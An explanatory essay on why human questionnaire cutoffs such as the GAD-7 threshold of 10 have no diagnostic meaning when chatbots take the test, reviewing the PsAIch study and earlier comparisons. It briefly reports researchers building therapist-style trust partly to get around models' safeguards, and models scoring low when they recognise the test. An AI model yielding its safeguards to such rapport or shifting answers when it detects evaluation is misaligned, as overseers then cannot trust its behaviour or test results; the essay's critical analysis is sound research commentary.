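# Why clinical cutoff scores lose their meaning when a language model takes the test

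## How a clinical cutoff gets its meaning

A clinical cutoff is a questionnaire score at or above which a person counts as likely to have a condition, or to have it at a given severity. Doctors and survey researchers use cutoffs for anxiety, depression, autism and many other conditions because a questionnaire costs far less than an interview with a specialist. Some researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report totals above the human cutoffs. For example, *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) lists totals from 0 to 12 on an anxiety scale whose usual cutoff is 10, with the caveat that the human ranges have no diagnostic meaning for models.

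Researchers arrived at the cutoff of 10 by studying people; the wording of the questions doesn't determine it. What a doctor can infer about a patient from a total like that depends on those studies and on the kind of patients the doctor sees.

### The GAD-7

A screening questionnaire is a short set of questions used to identify which people in a large group should be assessed further. The GAD-7, one of the most widely used, screens for generalised anxiety disorder. People with this disorder have excessive anxiety on most days for at least six months, struggle to control their worry, and have several other symptoms, such as restlessness, muscle tension or poor sleep.

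In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) built the scale from 13 candidate items. Nine covered the symptom criteria in the DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time, and four came from a review of older anxiety scales. They kept the seven items that correlated most strongly with the 13-item total. Each describes a problem, such as "Trouble relaxing", and the respondent marks how often it has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 21.

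Totals of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Labelled ranges like these, derived from studies of people, are human reference bands. Spitzer and colleagues proposed these bands tentatively, by analogy with those of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Patients in higher bands reported more days in the previous three months on which symptoms had interfered with their usual activities: about 4 days for scores of 0 to 4, 7.5 in the mild band, 10.7 in the moderate band and 16.8 in the severe band. This rise supports reading higher scores as worse anxiety, but it does not show that 5 or 15 is the right cutoff.

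### Thresholds that mark a place in a group

One way to interpret a score is to see how unusual it is. A norm-referenced score is a score read by its place in the distribution of a defined reference group, and researchers obtain that distribution by giving the questionnaire to a large sample of the group. To put different questionnaires on a common footing they often convert raw scores to T-scores, which rescale the results so that the reference group has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

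T = 50 + 10 × (x − M) / SD

Here x is the person's raw score, and M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the reference group.

*Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7* (Kliem, Sachser and colleagues, 2025) reports norms from a representative sample of 2,519 people in Germany. The mean was 2.18 and the standard deviation 3.28, so a raw score of 10 becomes a T-score of 50 + 10 × (10 − 2.18) / 3.28, or about 74. The paper also cites a nationally representative sample from the United Kingdom with a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 5.68, which gives the same raw score a T-score of about 58. The same answers therefore look extreme compared with the German sample but only somewhat high compared with the British one.

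The choice of norms can change the label a score receives. In *Towards standardization of measuring anxiety and depression*, Elsman, Flens and colleagues (2022) set the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety at T-scores of 55, 60 and 70 on the PROMIS anxiety item bank. If the same thresholds were applied to the GAD-7, a raw score of 10 would count as severe by German norms and mild by British ones. This is only an illustration, since the two instruments have different items.

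T-scores are also easy to misread when most people score near zero, as they do on the GAD-7. Almost half the German sample scored 0. On a bell curve, only about 1% of people would be as far above the mean as a score of 10, but 4.3% of the sample scored 10 or more. Kliem and colleagues therefore published percentiles, and a score of 10 is at roughly the 97th for the whole sample.

A norm table shows only how rare a score is. Any threshold defined as a position in a group will flag roughly the same share of that group whether its members are mostly well or mostly ill. Kliem and colleagues could not examine how well the GAD-7 detects generalized anxiety disorder in their sample, because nobody had interviewed the participants to find out who had it.

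### Thresholds that predict a diagnosis

The familiar cutoff of 10, by contrast, is criterion-referenced, meaning it was chosen because it best predicts an independent outcome, in this case a clinician's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues recruited patients at 15 primary care clinics in the United States and had them fill in the questionnaire before seeing their doctor. Within a week, one of two mental health professionals gave 965 of the patients a structured psychiatric interview by telephone, without knowing their questionnaire results. The interviews identified 73 people with generalised anxiety disorder and 892 without it.

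People with the disorder scored 14.4 on average and people without it 4.9, but both groups spread widely around their means and their scores overlapped. Wherever one draws the line, then, it will misclassify somebody. Two fractions describe how. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who score at or above the cutoff. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who score below it. Raising the cutoff spares more healthy people a false alarm and misses more of the ill, as the results from the 965 interviews show:

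| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 76% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 82% | 23% | 29% |
| 12 | 73% | 89% | 16% | 35% |
| 15 | 48% | 95% | 9% | 42% |

At a cutoff of 15, the questionnaire raises few false alarms but misses more than half of the true cases. The sum of sensitivity and specificity in the study is highest at 10, and one common rule is to choose the cutoff that maximizes this sum. That rule gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A clinic that has plenty of interviewers and strongly wants to avoid missing anyone might reasonably prefer 8.

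The best cutoff also depends on the population. *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a study of pregnant women, found a best cutoff of 7 using the same kind of rule, but sensitivity at that score was only 73% and specificity 67%. In *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 studies that had compared the GAD-7 with diagnostic interviews. At a cutoff of 10, or the nearest one available, they estimated a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 91%. The questionnaire therefore caught closer to two cases in three in the pooled later evidence, compared with about nine in ten in the original study. Sensitivity in single studies ranged from 9% to 91%. The participants included students, migrant workers and people with epilepsy or cancer, and Aktürk and colleagues advise treating their summary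 figures as rough averages.

All of these populations are human, and every study in the pool compared scores with a diagnostic interview. Even so, the accuracy of a score of 10 in one group poorly predicted its accuracy in another.

### What a positive screen is worth

Sensitivity and specificity describe the scores of people whose condition is already known. To infer an unknown condition from a score, a doctor also needs the prevalence, the share of people in the population who have the condition.

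The original figures for a cutoff of 10 are 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity. If 1,000 people take the questionnaire and 5% of them have the disorder, it flags about 45 of the 50 people with the disorder and wrongly flags 171 (18%) of the 950 without it. About 216 people therefore screen positive, but only 45 of them, or 21%, have the disorder. The 5% rate is realistic, since the estimates Spitzer and colleagues cite run from 1.6% to 5.0% in the general population and from 2.8% to 8.5% in general medical practice.

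Now suppose that half of the 1,000 people have the condition, as might happen in a service that accepts only patients whom other doctors already suspect of having it. The questionnaire flags 445 of the 500 people who have the condition and 90 of the 500 who don't. The share of positive screens that are correct rises to 83%, even though the questions, the answers and the cutoff haven't changed.

In general, for prevalence p, the share of positive screens that are true cases is

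(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A positive screen multiplies the odds of having the disorder by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 5 here. This raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1:4 at 5% prevalence, and from 1:1 to about 5:1 at 50%. With these figures, a positive screen is more likely to be wrong than right when prevalence is below about 17%.

The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed as prevalence changes, which makes the questionnaire look more stable than it is. Aktürk and colleagues found that sensitivity varied with prevalence. With their pooled figures and a prevalence of 12%, about 156 people in 1,000 would screen positive, and 77 of them would have the disorder. A score of 10 can mean roughly a one-in-five chance of having the disorder, an even chance, or a better than four-in-five chance, depending on who took the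 test.

This is one reason a screen is not a diagnosis. Another is that the GAD-7 covers only the last two weeks, while the diagnosis requires six months of symptoms. In the original study, a third of the patients who scored 10 or more had not had symptoms for that long. Spitzer and colleagues describe the result as a probable diagnosis that needs to be confirmed by further evaluation. Aktürk and colleagues say more firmly that the questionnaire alone can neither establish an anxiety disorder nor rule one out.

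### Keying, reliability and validity

Comparing a total score with a cutoff is meaningful only if the total measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists treat the answers as signs of a latent trait, a quantity such as anxiety that can't be observed directly.

An item's keying is the direction in which it counts. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. In a personality questionnaire, "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. Many scales mix the two so that a habit of agreeing with everything partly cancels out. The GAD-7 has no reverse-keyed items. Every item describes a problem and each step to the right adds a point, so a respondent who ticks the last column for every item without reading any of them scores 21.

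Reliability is the consistency of the scores. One form of it, internal consistency, is how strongly the items of a scale vary together, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, alpha approaches 1. Spitzer and colleagues found an alpha of 0.92 for the GAD-7. They also checked reliability over time by sending patients the items again within a week. The two sets of scores agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither figure shows what the scale measures. If some people ticked the left column throughout and others the right, for reasons unrelated to anxiety, alpha would still be very high.

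Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A questionnaire can therefore be valid for screening adults in primary care and have no established validity for anything else. The comparison with interviews is one kind of evidence, and the pattern of correlations with other measures is another. The GAD-7 correlated at 0.72 and 0.74 with two older anxiety scales, as expected, but it correlated about as strongly, at 0.75, with a depression scale. Spitzer and colleagues needed a further analysis of how the items grouped together to argue that anxiety and depression were separate dimensions in their data, so even in people it takes some work to establish what a high total reflects.

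### A language model as respondent

A language model's developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes published questionnaires, their scoring rules and discussions of both. They then train it to behave as an assistant, which also shapes how it describes itself. When a researcher presents a GAD-7 item, the model generates an answer from whatever precedes the item in the conversation, including any instructions, earlier exchanges and its own previous answers. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four published inventories of personality, values, moral views and socially aversive traits such as narcissism, but not on the GAD-7. The models matched items to the traits they measure with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. They recalled the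 items' wording much less well, so some of that success may be ordinary reading comprehension. A reader who has never seen a questionnaire can still guess that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion. When told to answer an item so as to obtain the lowest, middle or highest score, the more advanced models missed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale. A patient could steer a GAD-7 total just as easily, since it is obvious what the items measure, but the cutoff comes from patients who were filling in a form before a doctor's appointment and had lived through the two weeks it covered.

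### What a cutoff presupposes

Reading a score of 10 on the GAD-7 as a sign of probable anxiety disorder takes four things for granted:

- There is a reference population to which the respondent belongs, or which the respondent at least resembles. It supplies the mean and standard deviation for a T-score and the prevalence for interpreting a positive screen.
- There is an independent diagnosis, reached without looking at the score, that sorts respondents into those who have the condition and those who do not.
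- Respondents understand the items as the developers intended. Kliem and colleagues tested one consequence of this assumption and found that the items related to anxiety in the same way for men and women and for younger and older people.
- The answers depend on the content of the items. Researchers do not simply trust people on this point either: Kliem and colleagues checked their results by repeating the analyses without 87 participants whose answers formed inconsistent patterns.

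Experiments can investigate whether a language model meets the conditions on understanding and content, but no reference population or independent diagnosis exists for it. A model's GAD-7 total of 12 can still be converted to a T-score of about 80 using the German norms. However, that score compares the model with residents of Germany, a population it does not belong to. No published GAD-7 cutoff is based on a distribution of scores from models.

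The missing diagnosis is the more serious gap. Sensitivity is the proportion of respondents with the condition who score at or above the cutoff. If nobody has validated the GAD-7 among night-shift workers in a particular country, its sensitivity for them is unknown, but interviewers could measure it by diagnosing a sample. For language models, sensitivity and specificity are undefined, because there is no accepted account of what would make a model a case of generalised anxiety disorder.

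A clinician could not establish how many models have the disorder by interviewing them by text and applying the diagnostic criteria. Those criteria include six months of symptoms, among them muscle tension and disturbed sleep. Interviews with people also consist of talk, but a diagnosis in people is tied to matters outside the interview, such as days lost to illness and response to treatment. An interview with a model would produce more text of the kind that the questionnaire already collected, and a match between the two would show only that the model describes itself consistently. There would still be no prevalence to put into the formula that gave 21% in one human population and 83% in another.

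## Reading a report that a model scored above the threshold

The best-documented report of language models scoring above clinical cutoffs is *When AI Takes the Couch*, by Afshin Khadangi and four colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. They gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini more than twenty questionnaires, most of them clinical. The first version appeared in December 2025. A much longer version, from July 2026, treats the human thresholds more cautiously and adds experiments that show how much a total score can depend on the conversation before the questionnaire.

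### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi and colleagues call their procedure PsAIch, short for Psychotherapy-inspired AI Characterisation. They first told each chatbot that it was the client and they were the therapist. They then asked it about its early years, relationships, self-criticism and fears, using a list of questions meant for human therapists, and reassured it with statements such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They did this partly to build apparent trust that they could later use to get around the models' safeguards.

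After this conversation, the researchers gave the questionnaires to the same "client" and asked it to answer as honestly as it could about its own typical experience. They changed the time windows, so that "over the past week" became "over your recent interactions with users", and scored the answers using the published rules for people. They gave each questionnaire in two formats, one item per message and all items in a single message.

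In reply to the open questions, Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". Grok wrote of frustration at hitting "invisible walls". No prompt had described training as a childhood or a punishment. But a chatbot asked about its early years has few facts about itself to draw on other than its training.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, refused the role of client. It turned the conversation to the researchers' own wellbeing and declined to answer the questionnaires as if it were describing an inner life. Khadangi and colleagues call this a negative control, and it does show that whether a chatbot produces a total depends on its developer's choices. But a refusal is missing data, not a low score, so a reader comparing products should not record Claude as the healthy one. In the July version, when a chatbot in one later session declined all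 seven GAD-7 items, the researchers properly left the recorded zero out of the averages.

### One product, several totals

The December version includes these GAD-7 totals, out of 21:

| Configuration | One item per message | Whole questionnaire in one message |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
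| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's thinking settings control how much it reasons before it answers. With extended thinking, it screens positive at the usual cutoff of 10 when given the items one at a time, but scores zero when given them all together. Gemini scores higher when given the whole questionnaire at once, and its faster variant crosses the cutoff only then.

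Scores on some other scales differ even more between formats. On a worry questionnaire with totals from 16 to 80, ChatGPT with extended thinking scored 80 in one format and 16 in the other. On an autism screen with a maximum of 42, ChatGPT's instant setting scored 3 when given one item at a time and 30 when given the whole form in a single message, so even for ChatGPT the single message does not always lower the total. The table gives only one total per configuration and doesn't show how much it would change if the test were repeated.

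Khadangi and colleagues suggest that the totals were low because the models recognised the test. When ChatGPT and Grok saw all of it, they often named it and then reported few or no symptoms. This is plausible, since people also present themselves favourably when they can tell what a form is for, but it doesn't settle which total to compare with the cutoff. The patients whose interviews produced the cutoff of 10 filled in the GAD-7 as a complete form, with no course of therapy questions beforehand. Giving a model the whole questionnaire is closer to that procedure, and all three ChatGPT settings scored 0 in that format.

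The main text of the December version also contradicts its table. The text describes ChatGPT's GAD-7 totals as rarely zero and attributes the higher ones mainly to whole-questionnaire prompts. In the table, four of the six ChatGPT totals are zero, including all three from whole-questionnaire prompts, and the abstract matches the table.

The caption of the December table also misstated the human reference bands. It gave 6 to 10 as mild, 11 to 15 as moderate and 16 to 21 as severe, but the published bands start at 5, 10 and 15, as the same version correctly stated elsewhere. The July version corrected the caption, which moves Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 15 from moderate to severe.

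### Scales made for other respondents

The GAD-7 is at least designed for adults to answer about themselves. Several of the other questionnaires are designed for a particular group of people, or are completed by someone other than the person being assessed.

The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale screens women around the time they give birth, and the Geriatric Depression Scale screens older people. Gemini 3.0 Pro, answering item by item, scored 22 out of 30 on the Edinburgh scale, where 10 or more may indicate depression, and 24 out of 30 on the geriatric scale, which falls in the severe band. The developers of both scales largely left out physical symptoms of depression, such as tiredness, because new mothers and older people are often tired for other reasons. A doctor would want a new validation study before applying the postnatal cutoff to a 70-year-old man. In December, Khadangi and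 colleagues described some of the chatbots' scores as "compatible with major depressive episodes in perinatal or geriatric samples", although chatbots belong to neither group.

A parent or teacher fills in the Vanderbilt scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) about a child. For the Young Mania Rating Scale, a clinician interviews the patient and scores what they hear and see, including the patient's speech and appearance. The December version listed both scales among its self-report measures and had the chatbots answer for themselves. ChatGPT screened positive for inattentive ADHD on the Vanderbilt scale, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 26 out of 60 for mania. Because both scales rely on an outside observer, a self-rated version is a different instrument, and the usual cutoffs would need new evidence even when people take it.

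The battery also included the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which researchers have used to study the effects of psilocybin, a hallucinogen. Grok 4 Expert and Gemini 3.0 Pro both scored the maximum of 150 when given the items one at a time, but Grok scored 0 when given the whole questionnaire at once. Nobody would infer from the 150 that Grok had a mystical experience, and the same caution is reasonable for the shame and dissociation scores from the same sessions.

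### The claims in December and in July

The December abstract reported that, by human cutoffs, all three models "meet or exceed thresholds for overlapping syndromes". It also introduced the term "synthetic psychopathology" for the chatbots' distress-like self-descriptions. Later in the paper, the authors asked readers to treat the cutoffs as "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis" and denied that an autism score of 38 showed that Gemini had autism. Despite these caveats, the headline finding was a comparison with the cutoffs.

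In the press, The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* repeated the comparison, setting Gemini's autism score of 38 beside the threshold of 32 and its dissociation score of 88 beside a threshold of 30. The article reported that question format mattered and that the researchers did not claim the models were conscious. It left out the warning about metaphor, the faster Gemini variant's scores of 21 for autism and 12 for dissociation in the same item-by-item format, and a Grok configuration's autism score of 40.

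The July version uses the human bands as a common descriptive scale with "no diagnostic meaning for the models". Khadangi and colleagues still use the term synthetic psychopathology, but now as a label for structured self-descriptions of distress that researchers can elicit and alter. They also still report the share of sessions in the "moderate or severe" range. Given the caveat, that phrase can only mean a score of 10 or more, so a reader can substitute the number without losing information.

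### Four ways of conducting the interview

The July version includes an experiment that tests how the interviewer affects the score. It covered 100 sessions across two variants of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. Each session began in a new conversation with memory switched off. The chatbot answered thirteen open questions, such as "If you have an 'inner critic', what does it say?", and did two unrelated tasks. It then received the seven GAD-7 items one at a time, followed by a question about whether it recognised the test.

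Only the interviewer's style differed between the four groups of 25 sessions:

| Style | Instructions | Mean GAD-7 | Scored 10 or more | Scored 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Client and therapist, with support and validation | 13.1 | 80% | 32% |
| Cognitive therapy | Client and therapist; after each answer, find a negative belief in it and restate it in balanced terms | 14.0 | 96% | 40% |
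| Neutral | Respondent and interviewer, with no emotional reassurance | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | Client role offered, with an invitation to say so if claims to feelings or symptoms would mislead | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The boundary figures cover 24 sessions because of the one refusal. In the neutral style, a mean of 0.04 over 25 sessions is a total of one point across 175 answers. Percentages from groups of 25 are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warm style's 80% runs from 61% to 91%, but the gap between the styles is large enough to be clear anyway.

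When asked at the end, the chatbots named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. They scored 14 in one style and 0 in another, so recognising the test cannot alone account for low scores, contrary to what the December explanation suggested. Because the question came after the seventh item, the answers show only that the chatbots could identify the test once they had seen all of it, not whether they had recognised it while answering.

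The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth either. The boundary prompt invites the chatbot to deny having an inner life and tells it to avoid clinical diagnostic language, so the zero scores are partly the chatbot following instructions. The neutral prompt has no such invitation, so its result is more informative. But it also drops the client role, discourages extra narrative and asks for shorter answers. The thirteen-point difference could come from the role, the warmth or both. Another experiment in the July version varied role and warmth separately but did not include the GAD-7.

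The cognitive therapy result is odd if the total is read as a patient's anxiety, because the chatbots produced their highest scores after restating thirteen answers in a more balanced way. But the procedure first required them to find a negative belief in each answer, so the conversation already contained thirteen such beliefs when they took the questionnaire. That may be why the scores didn't fall, though the experiment didn't test this.

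In the warm and cognitive therapy styles, the average answer to an item was close to 2, which means "more than half the days" in the last two weeks. A chatbot in a new conversation with memory switched off has no record of those weeks.

The cutoff is hard to apply mainly because the experimenter's choice of interview style can determine how many sessions score positive. With the same products, the same open questions and the same seven items, the share of sessions scoring 10 or higher was 0% in two styles, 80% in a third and 96% in a fourth. Interviewers influence people's answers too, but patients who took the GAD-7 twice within a week gave similar totals. If a patient scored 13 with a friendly nurse and 0 with a brisk one, a doctor would disregard both scores and do a proper interview.

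Khadangi and colleagues argue that neutral safety tests may miss language that users meet in intimate conversations, and the experiment supports them on this point. A company that offers a chatbot for emotional support therefore has good reason to test it under warm questioning. That reason concerns what the chatbot writes to users in a given setting, and it doesn't depend on the GAD-7 having a cutoff. With people, an independent diagnosis could show whether the warm or the neutral interview gave the more accurate total, but no such diagnosis exists for chatbots.

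### The case for a stable pattern

Khadangi and colleagues argue that something more stable underlies the changing totals. Their July dataset contains 525 sessions from four experiments, including the one on interview style. They coded the open answers for eleven themes with the condition labels hidden, then counted the themes in each session. The themes included shame, evaluation pressure, fear of replacement, training, and limits or constraints.

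The themes were hard to remove. When the researchers put every question to a new chat, with no earlier answers visible, the sessions still contained 96% as many themes as continuous conversations did. Themes did become more frequent as a continuous conversation went on, but a chatbot gradually adopting a distressed character explains little of the total. Banning words such as "training" and "developers" cut explicit talk of training from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, while shame-related content stayed at 42% to 44%. In other sessions, the researchers interrupted after five questions with a summary stating that the client felt no shame or fear, and told the chatbot to treat it as authoritative. Neither this nor presenting the interview as a performance review, with no therapist, detectably reduced the number of themes.

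These are real findings about the chatbots' output, and they count against the idea that the words "client" and "therapist" merely set off a script, but some of the support is weaker than it looks. The July version emphasizes that the first answers contained as many themes in continuous conversations as in reset ones. But the two conditions are identical at the first question, because the chatbot has received only the same instructions. The first answers do show that the themes were available from the start, but their equal number in the two conditions is not further evidence of this.

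The questions also account for some of the themes. "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" drew the most, about 4.5 per answer, and evaluation pressure is one of the themes counted. Even the performance review asked about a recurring fear and a past failure. Other themes are plain facts about any chatbot, so one that mentions its training when asked about its earliest "days" has answered accurately. Khadangi and colleagues note that their correcting summary repeated some of the concepts they were counting, which may have kept those concepts in the conversation.

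Suppose, all the same, that the pattern is as stable as they believe. To support a reading of the GAD-7, the total would have to follow it. Khadangi and colleagues divided the themes into an emotional group, including shame and fear of replacement, and a structural group, including training and limits. The averages per answer in the interview experiment can be set beside the totals:

| Style | Emotional themes | Structural themes | Mean GAD-7 |
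|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1.78 | 1.99 | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapy | 2.39 | 2.07 | 14.0 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 2.54 | 0.04 |
| Boundary | 0.27 | 2.74 | 0.00 |

The structural themes persist in every style and are most frequent where the GAD-7 total is zero. The total rises and falls with the emotional themes, which the interviewer can largely switch off, so the GAD-7 isn't measuring whatever is stable in these chatbots.

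Khadangi and colleagues also point out that worry and shame dominate both the open answers and the questionnaire scores. In a person, this agreement would be some evidence that both reflect the same underlying trait. Here, however, both came from one conversation. When a chatbot reached the first GAD-7 item, it generated its answer from text that included its own thirteen answers about fear and failure, so agreement is expected. None of the four styles included a group that received the GAD-7 in an otherwise empty chat.

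Even if a model's total score followed a stable pattern, it would still need its own cutoff. The cutoff of 10 is based on psychiatric interviews, and more sessions with chatbots cannot replace them. The July version leaves open whether the pattern predicts anything a model does outside those sessions.

### Earlier comparisons with human norms

Researchers were comparing language models with human clinical norms well before PsAIch. In *Mind the (AI) Gap* (2024), Hamalwa treated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as "patients" and gave them the PID-5, a 220-item inventory of traits associated with personality disorders. Each trait score is an average between 0 and 3. GPT-4 scored 2.56 for anxiousness, which is a T-score of about 71 relative to a representative human sample with a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.73.

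Hamalwa also described GPT-4's hostility as high and linked its profile to borderline and paranoid personality disorders. The norms in the same paper give little support for this. GPT-4's hostility score of 1.10 corresponds to a T-score of about 53, close to the human average. Its score for suspiciousness, the trait most expected in a paranoid personality, was 0.86, slightly below the human mean of 0.95. GPT-4 also scored well below average for callousness, deceitfulness and irresponsibility. So even someone who accepted the human norms should have rejected part of the clinical reading.

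In a better-known example, from dementia screening, *Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024) tested five chatbots on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test of memory, attention, language, drawing and orientation. A total below 26 out of 30 suggests mild cognitive impairment. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The paper concluded that almost all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment and that "older" ones did worse, as older patients do.

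Dayan and colleagues published the study in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which publishes light-hearted research. They state in their limitations that they used the clinical terms only as metaphor. BMJ Group (2024), the journal's publisher, ended its press release with a line from the paper about neurologists soon treating "virtual patients".

ChatGPT 4 and Claude each lost three points on drawing tasks and two on orientation, and both would have passed with the two orientation points. They gave the date correctly but didn't state where they were, and Claude replied that the place depended on the user's location. That reply is reasonable for a program that can answer users anywhere, though failing to name the building and the city would be a worrying sign in a clinic patient.

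A scoring rule meant for people could also have changed the result. *Cognitive Domain Impairments in Chronic Painful Temporomandibular Disorders*, a study of patients with jaw pain, added a point for anyone with 12 or fewer years of education. That point would raise ChatGPT 4 and Claude to 26, but the rule can't sensibly be applied to either model.

Gemini's results look more alarming beside patients' scores. According to *Post-COVID-19 Cognitive Dysfunction*, people with mild cognitive impairment average 22.1 on the MoCA and people with Alzheimer's disease 16.2, almost exactly the scores of Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.0. Doctors read a low score as a possible sign that a patient has lost abilities, but Gemini 1.0 had not declined and was simply an earlier model that scored lower than its successor. The cutoff of 26 also transfers poorly between human populations. In *Population‐Based Norms for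 the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in Arab Adults*, at least a fifth of the sample scored 21 or lower.

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment that also used score bands meant for people. GPT-4 took the part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that measures anxiety at the present moment. Its 20 items give a total between 20 and 80, which researchers commonly divide into low (20 to 37), moderate (38 to 44) and high (45 to 80). GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no added text. The average rose to 67.8 when a first-person story of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, preceded every item. Averages for individual stories ranged from 61.6 for a road accident to 77.2 for a military story. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story brought the overall average down to 44.4.

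A questionnaire about the present moment should respond to circumstances, so a change in GPT-4's score is not a problem in itself. But it is unclear whose state the answers describe. Each item, such as "I am tense", followed a first-person story, and GPT-4 may simply have continued in the narrator's voice, although the instructions asked about its current state. Ben-Zion and colleagues say that they use "anxiety" metaphorically, and they included a useful control. Neutral text produced lower totals than any of the traumatic stories, which suggests that the emotional content mattered, not just the extra text. This compares GPT-4's scores only with each other, so it doesn't require the human score bands. Calling 67.8 "high anxiety" adds only the band that a person with the same total would fall into.

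## Deciding who the respondent is and fixing how the test is given

A human norm assumes that one identifiable person answered one form in one sitting, under much the same procedure as everyone else. With a language model, the tester first has to decide what the score describes, and then make many procedural choices that a test manual would normally specify.

### Candidates for the respondent

The broadest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are fixed by training and shared by every conversation with the model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews a philosophical debate about which part of a language model, if any, could have a mind. One objection to the weights, which the paper takes from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that they behave so differently across contexts that no single description fits them. Testers face this problem too, whatever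 they think about minds, because a score for the weights would have to summarise the model's answers in every context it might run in, including those where a user has asked it to play a villain.

A product mode, such as ChatGPT with extended thinking, is narrower. It consists of the weights plus the developer's standing instructions and settings. A score for a product mode describes how the product answers someone who opens it and changes nothing, which is probably what most readers of a headline about an anxious chatbot have in mind. But a product's default character is not fixed either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, reports that a model can drift away from its usual assistant character in some natural conversations, even when nobody is trying to cause this.

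A tester can also assign a persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms and gave them a 12-item clinical scale that runs from 0 to 36. The average totals were 29.0, 18.5 and 1.2, and without a persona the models averaged 14.7. The first three figures show that the models could follow a description, but they are scores for the characters. They are useful to a researcher who wants simulated patients, but a buyer can learn little about the product from them.

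The narrowest candidate for the respondent is a single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him about what happens when a product switches to another model partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same entity continues, while they lean towards counting two. They also take seriously the view that the persona is the right unit. If the respondent is a conversation, a hundred new chats are a hundred respondents, and opening another chat doesn't retest any of them.

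A tester can name the unit being tested and treat everything else as a condition of testing, without settling the philosophical question of who the respondent is. For most practical purposes, the best unit is one mode of a product at a dated version, because that is what people can buy, regulate or fix.

### Fresh context or running conversation

A tester can put all the items into one conversation, where the model sees its earlier answers, or start a new conversation for each item. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, moral views and related traits, none of them a clinical screen, in Chinese and English. They sent each of the 157 items as a separate request with no history, and repeated the full set five times in each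 language. This prevents one answer from influencing the next. But if each conversation counts as a separate respondent, then each respondent answered only one item and none completed a questionnaire.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (AAAI conference, 2026), compared testing models with and without showing them the earlier questions and answers. Its test framework, PERSIST, covers 29 models and two personality questionnaires with five-point answers. Showing the earlier questions and answers made the four models with more than 50 billion parameters more consistent, but made the 19 smaller ones much less consistent.

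The conversation before the questionnaire also matters. Average GAD-7 scores ranged from 0 to 14 across four interviewer styles. Some conversations have much less effect. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their models talk for 18 turns with a partner who listened and asked simple questions, and average self-reported ADHD scores moved by no more than 0.2 points between the sixth turn and the last in any assigned persona. The partner was told not to share opinions or influence the speaker, so the result shows stability in a neutral conversation and can't be extended to an emotional one.

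### Order and wording of the items

Tosato and colleagues put the items in 250 random orders while holding everything else constant. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest would have a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. If the seven GAD-7 items varied that much, the total would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if the items varied independently and 2.1 if they all varied together. Variation of that size could move a total across a nearby cutoff, but it could not turn a 0 into a 14.

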